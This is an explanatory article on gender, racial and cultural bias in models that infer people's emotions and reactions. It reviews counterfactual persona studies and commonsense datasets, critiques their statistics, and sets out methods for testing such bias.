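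Huang and colleagues also checked whether the anonymised sentences still revealed gender. A simple classifier guessed it correctly 57% of the time, and they concluded that little gender information was left. That conclusion is hard to judge without knowing the mix of genders in the test. Among the GPT-2 stories whose protagonist had a clear gender, always guessing "male" would have been right 64% of the time.

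A stronger classifier, which read COMET's inferences about a whole story, reached 68%. COMET's inferences can't contain more information about the protagonist's gender than the anonymised story they came from, so removing names doesn't make a text neutral. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that COMET may have added some bias.

Hiding gender also doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, tested emotion classifiers on 1.7 million social media posts whose writers had tagged their own mood. The classifiers made more errors on men's posts, although the input didn't state the writer's gender. The language models they tested had the same problem.

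Human annotators also misidentify emotions more often in men's descriptions than in women's, with error rates of 27.8% and 23.6% in a set of 1,001 event descriptions with the emotion word removed. If men and women felt an emotion equally often, such annotators would find it about 6% more often in women's descriptions (0.764 / 0.722 = 1.058). Someone comparing inferred reactions could mistake this for a difference in feeling. The film study is less exposed to the problem because scriptwriters, rather than the characters themselves, write the descriptions.

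### Prejudice in commonsense collections

Event2Mind and ATOMIC replace people with variables, so few of their statements should be about a named social group. ConceptNet does not replace people this way. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined over 100,000 ConceptNet statements about 329 groups, including professions, religions and nationalities. One of the statements links lawyers to dishonesty.

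Two classifiers, one for sentiment and one for how favourably a sentence portrays a group, flagged 4.5% and 3.4% of the statements as positive or negative. They flagged 36.5% and 38.6% of the statements in GenericsKB, a collection of general statements taken from websites. These are rough estimates, because when people checked ConceptNet statements that the classifiers had flagged as prejudiced, they agreed with only 34% to 53% of the flags, depending on the classifier. The classifiers also missed many statements that people did consider prejudiced.

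Models can learn stereotypes. When researchers tested a version of COMET trained on ConceptNet instead of ATOMIC, one of its answers was that Muslims cause terrorism. The researchers had asked for ten answers for every group and relation, so the model had to list ten things that Muslims "cause", even though that question has no sensible answer. This doesn't excuse the answer, but it probably makes prejudice look more frequent than it would be in normal use.

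Mehrabi and colleagues then removed every statement that either classifier labeled positive or negative, and retrained COMET. The share of its answers that people judged neutral rose from 55.8% to 60.5%, while the quality score for its answers fell from 55.8 to 49.9. The same filter would ruin a model for inferring reactions, because it would remove feelings such as "betrayed" and "grateful" and leave the model able to predict only neutral ones.

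### Changing the gender of the person in the same event

A more direct test keeps the event fixed and changes the person. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues took 7,586 events from ISEAR, an international survey in which people described situations that had caused one of seven emotions. Five models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, named the main emotion they would feel in each situation, once as a man and once as a woman. The researchers repeated this with three wordings of the prompt. These are the totals for some of the emotions:

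| Emotion | Answering as a man | Answering as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

All five models followed the stereotype to different degrees. Llama 2 70B predicted anger 3,270 times for men and 645 times for women. The differences were smaller for GPT-4 and smallest for Mistral 7B.

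The set-up probably exaggerates the models' bias. Someone can be both angry and sad after an argument, but the models had to choose one emotion. If a model gives anger a probability of 52% for a man and 48% for a woman, with sadness making up the rest, its answer changes from anger to sadness even though the probabilities barely differ. One of the prompts also told the model that staying true to the "characteristics and attributes" of its role was critical, which probably encouraged stereotyped answers.

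To find out whether the differences matched what people had felt, the researchers compared Llama 2 13B's answers with the survey. Recall is the share of actual cases the model finds, and precision is the share of its predictions that are right, so

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{number of predictions}}{\text{number of actual cases}}.$$

For men's anger, recall was 0.93 and precision was 0.51, so the model predicted anger 1.8 times as often as men had reported it. For women's anger, recall was 0.49 and precision was 0.81, so the model predicted anger 0.6 times as often as women had reported it. It predicted sadness 2.1 times as often as reported for women and about as often as reported for men.

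ISEAR participants were asked for examples of each emotion, and the dataset has about equal numbers of them, so it can't show whether men get angry more often in everyday life. It does record what people felt in the events they described. The model had to predict those feelings, and the stereotype made its predictions worse.

### Newer models

These models are old now, and the results for newer ones are mixed. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, changed the gender in 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs. Six models, including GPT-5 mini, then chose the emotions each person probably felt from a list of 26. They could choose several, and they were judging someone else's emotions instead of playing a role.

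The paper concludes that most of the models show significant gender bias for at least one emotion. In its main results, three of the six models do, and only four of 155 comparisons are significant. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight would be significant by chance. GPT-5 mini showed no significant differences.

That doesn't show that the models are free of stereotypes, because the test compares total counts without matching the two versions of each description. Suppose that changing "man" to "woman" in 200 descriptions removes "anger" from 24 answers and adds it to 6, so the total falls from 100 to 82. Comparing the totals gives a *p*-value of 0.07, which is not significant. But if gender made no difference, anger should disappear about as often as it appears, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would have a probability of about 0.001. Herbert and colleagues may have missed differences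 of this kind.

AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) found a much clearer pattern for race in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano. Each model reacted to 600 news headlines as 12 different people, such as a 25-year-old Black man or a 60-year-old White woman, and rated its mood, anger, fear and three other states. In some prompts, they also stated whether the headline was true.

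Of the 96 comparisons between Black and White personas, 84 showed statistically significant differences, and 82 of those had more negative feelings for the Black persona. The pattern also held for headlines unrelated to race. Asian and female personas mostly received more negative ratings as well, while the effect of age varied.

AlDahoul and colleagues did not ask Black and White readers how they felt about the headlines, so the study can't show how much the ratings differ from real reactions. A news headline is also different from an everyday event. But the results show that some models from the past year or so still change a predicted reaction because of a single word about the person's race. All four models are small and inexpensive, and similar tests of the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find.

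### Whose common sense?

Which reactions seem typical also depends on who is asked. Rashkin and colleagues don't report which countries their annotators lived in. Several later tests used only people in the United States, or in the United States and the United Kingdom. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ATOMIC and similar collections as largely Western-centric.

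Naming a person's country changes the emotions that models predict. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) had four small models predict emotions for the ISEAR events while answering as people from 110 countries. For a big fight with one's parents, Gemma 2 predicted anger for an American and sadness for a Zambian. Across all the events, the models predicted shame more often for people from Asia and the Pacific, and fear and joy more often for people from Africa.

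These are the models' guesses, and their explanations often sound like a textbook. Llama 3.2 had to predict how someone would feel after a heated discussion with their spouse about a new house. Answering as a Chinese person, it predicted shame, with a reference to Confucian values. As an Indian, it predicted frustration, with a reference to cultural and family expectations. As an American, it predicted anxiety about the relationship, with no mention of culture.

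The researchers also compared the models' answers with those of survey respondents from 16 countries. The models identified joy correctly in at least 85% of cases in every country, but their accuracy for anger ranged from 33% in Sweden to 66% in Malawi. Respondents in different countries described different events, so this gap doesn't establish that the models are better at inferring Malawians' emotions than Swedes'.

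Another result in the same study needs confirmation. When the researchers added gender to the persona, accuracy for men's anger rose by exactly five percentage points in 15 of the 16 countries, and separate measurements would rarely match so closely.

Models do know something about other cultures. Tonga and colleagues had GPT-4o write ATOMIC-style statements about daily life in China, Indonesia, Japan, Egypt and England, on topics such as food, weddings and death. They generated them in English and in each country's own language, and two native speakers per country judged a sample:

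| Country | Correct, in English | Correct, in local language | Specific to the culture, in English | Specific to the culture, in local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.9% | 85.2% | 80.8% | 59.1% |
| Egypt | 89.2% | 82.8% | 56.9% | 13.4% |
| Japan | 88.3% | 83.4% | 72.7% | 55.9% |
| Indonesia | 81.0% | 70.7% | 40.0% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o was more often correct in English, even about countries where most people speak another language. The paper also reports that chains of statements fit together better in English, but this holds only when England is included. For the four countries in the table, the average is 70% in English and 72% in the local language.

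Many of the statements were not specific to the country, although the prompts asked for cultural knowledge. For example, only 13.4% of the Arabic statements about Egypt were specific to Egypt. This may mean that much of everyday common sense is widely shared, or that GPT-4o produces generic statements when it lacks local knowledge. The study also provides little evidence about feelings and motives, because it has no relation for intents and includes reactions only among the general effects of an action on other people.

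### Running the checks

The basic check is to change the person's gender or group and keep the event the same. Replacing words automatically takes little effort but introduces mistakes. The rules in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) swap gendered words throughout a text but don't change names. They would turn "Maria's husband forgets her birthday" into "Maria's wife forgets his birthday", so people should also check these changes.

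Names need a check of their own because they can suggest age, class and ethnicity as well as gender. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency-room decisions, separates these effects. It changes a patient's gender but keeps the name Keisha, then keeps the gender and replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, another name common among Black women. The same can be done with an everyday event:

| Comparison | What it measures |
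|---|---|
| "A man argues with a close friend" and "A woman argues with a close friend" | The effect of stated gender |
| "Jake argues with a close friend" and "Emily argues with a close friend" | The effect of gender together with whatever else the names suggest |
| "Emily argues with a close friend" and "Claire argues with a close friend" | How much answers change when only the name does |
| "A person argues with a close friend" and each of the first two | Whether the model treats one gender as the default |

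Testers should sample several answers for each version, as with any changed event, and count how often the answers change in each direction. Random variation turns anger into sadness about as often as sadness into anger, while a stereotype shifts answers mostly in one direction.

A difference between a model's estimates for two groups isn't necessarily an error. Herbert and colleagues point out that emotional expression may vary with gender, so a model could be right to adjust its estimates. Finding out requires asking people in both groups about the same event. Suppose women rate their fear when walking home late 0.2 points higher than men do on a five-point scale, and the model raises its rating by 0.8 points when "man" is changed to "woman". The model has the direction right but makes the difference four times as large as it is.

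*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for survey answers. It changes one detail of a respondent's profile, measures how much the model's answers shift, and compares that shift with the real difference between groups and with the variation between repeated runs. It also warns against a common measure of effect size, the average shift divided by how much the shift varies, because a model that shifts every answer by the same tiny amount gets a huge value.

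To measure cultural differences, researchers should ask people in several countries the same questions about the same events, in their own languages, and have native speakers check the translations. Agreement within each country is the baseline. If two people from the same country give matching reactions 60% of the time and two people from different countries do so 57% of the time, nationality explains very little of the disagreement. If the second figure is 35%, a single set of gold answers would be wrong for many people.

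Testers can then prompt the model twice, once without naming a country and once naming it. The answers given without a country show which country's annotators the model resembles by default. When the country is named, testers should check the variety of answers as well as the most common one. If Japanese annotators report shame, anger and relief after an argument, but the model predicts shame whenever the prompt includes "Japanese", naming the country has only led it to apply a stereotype.
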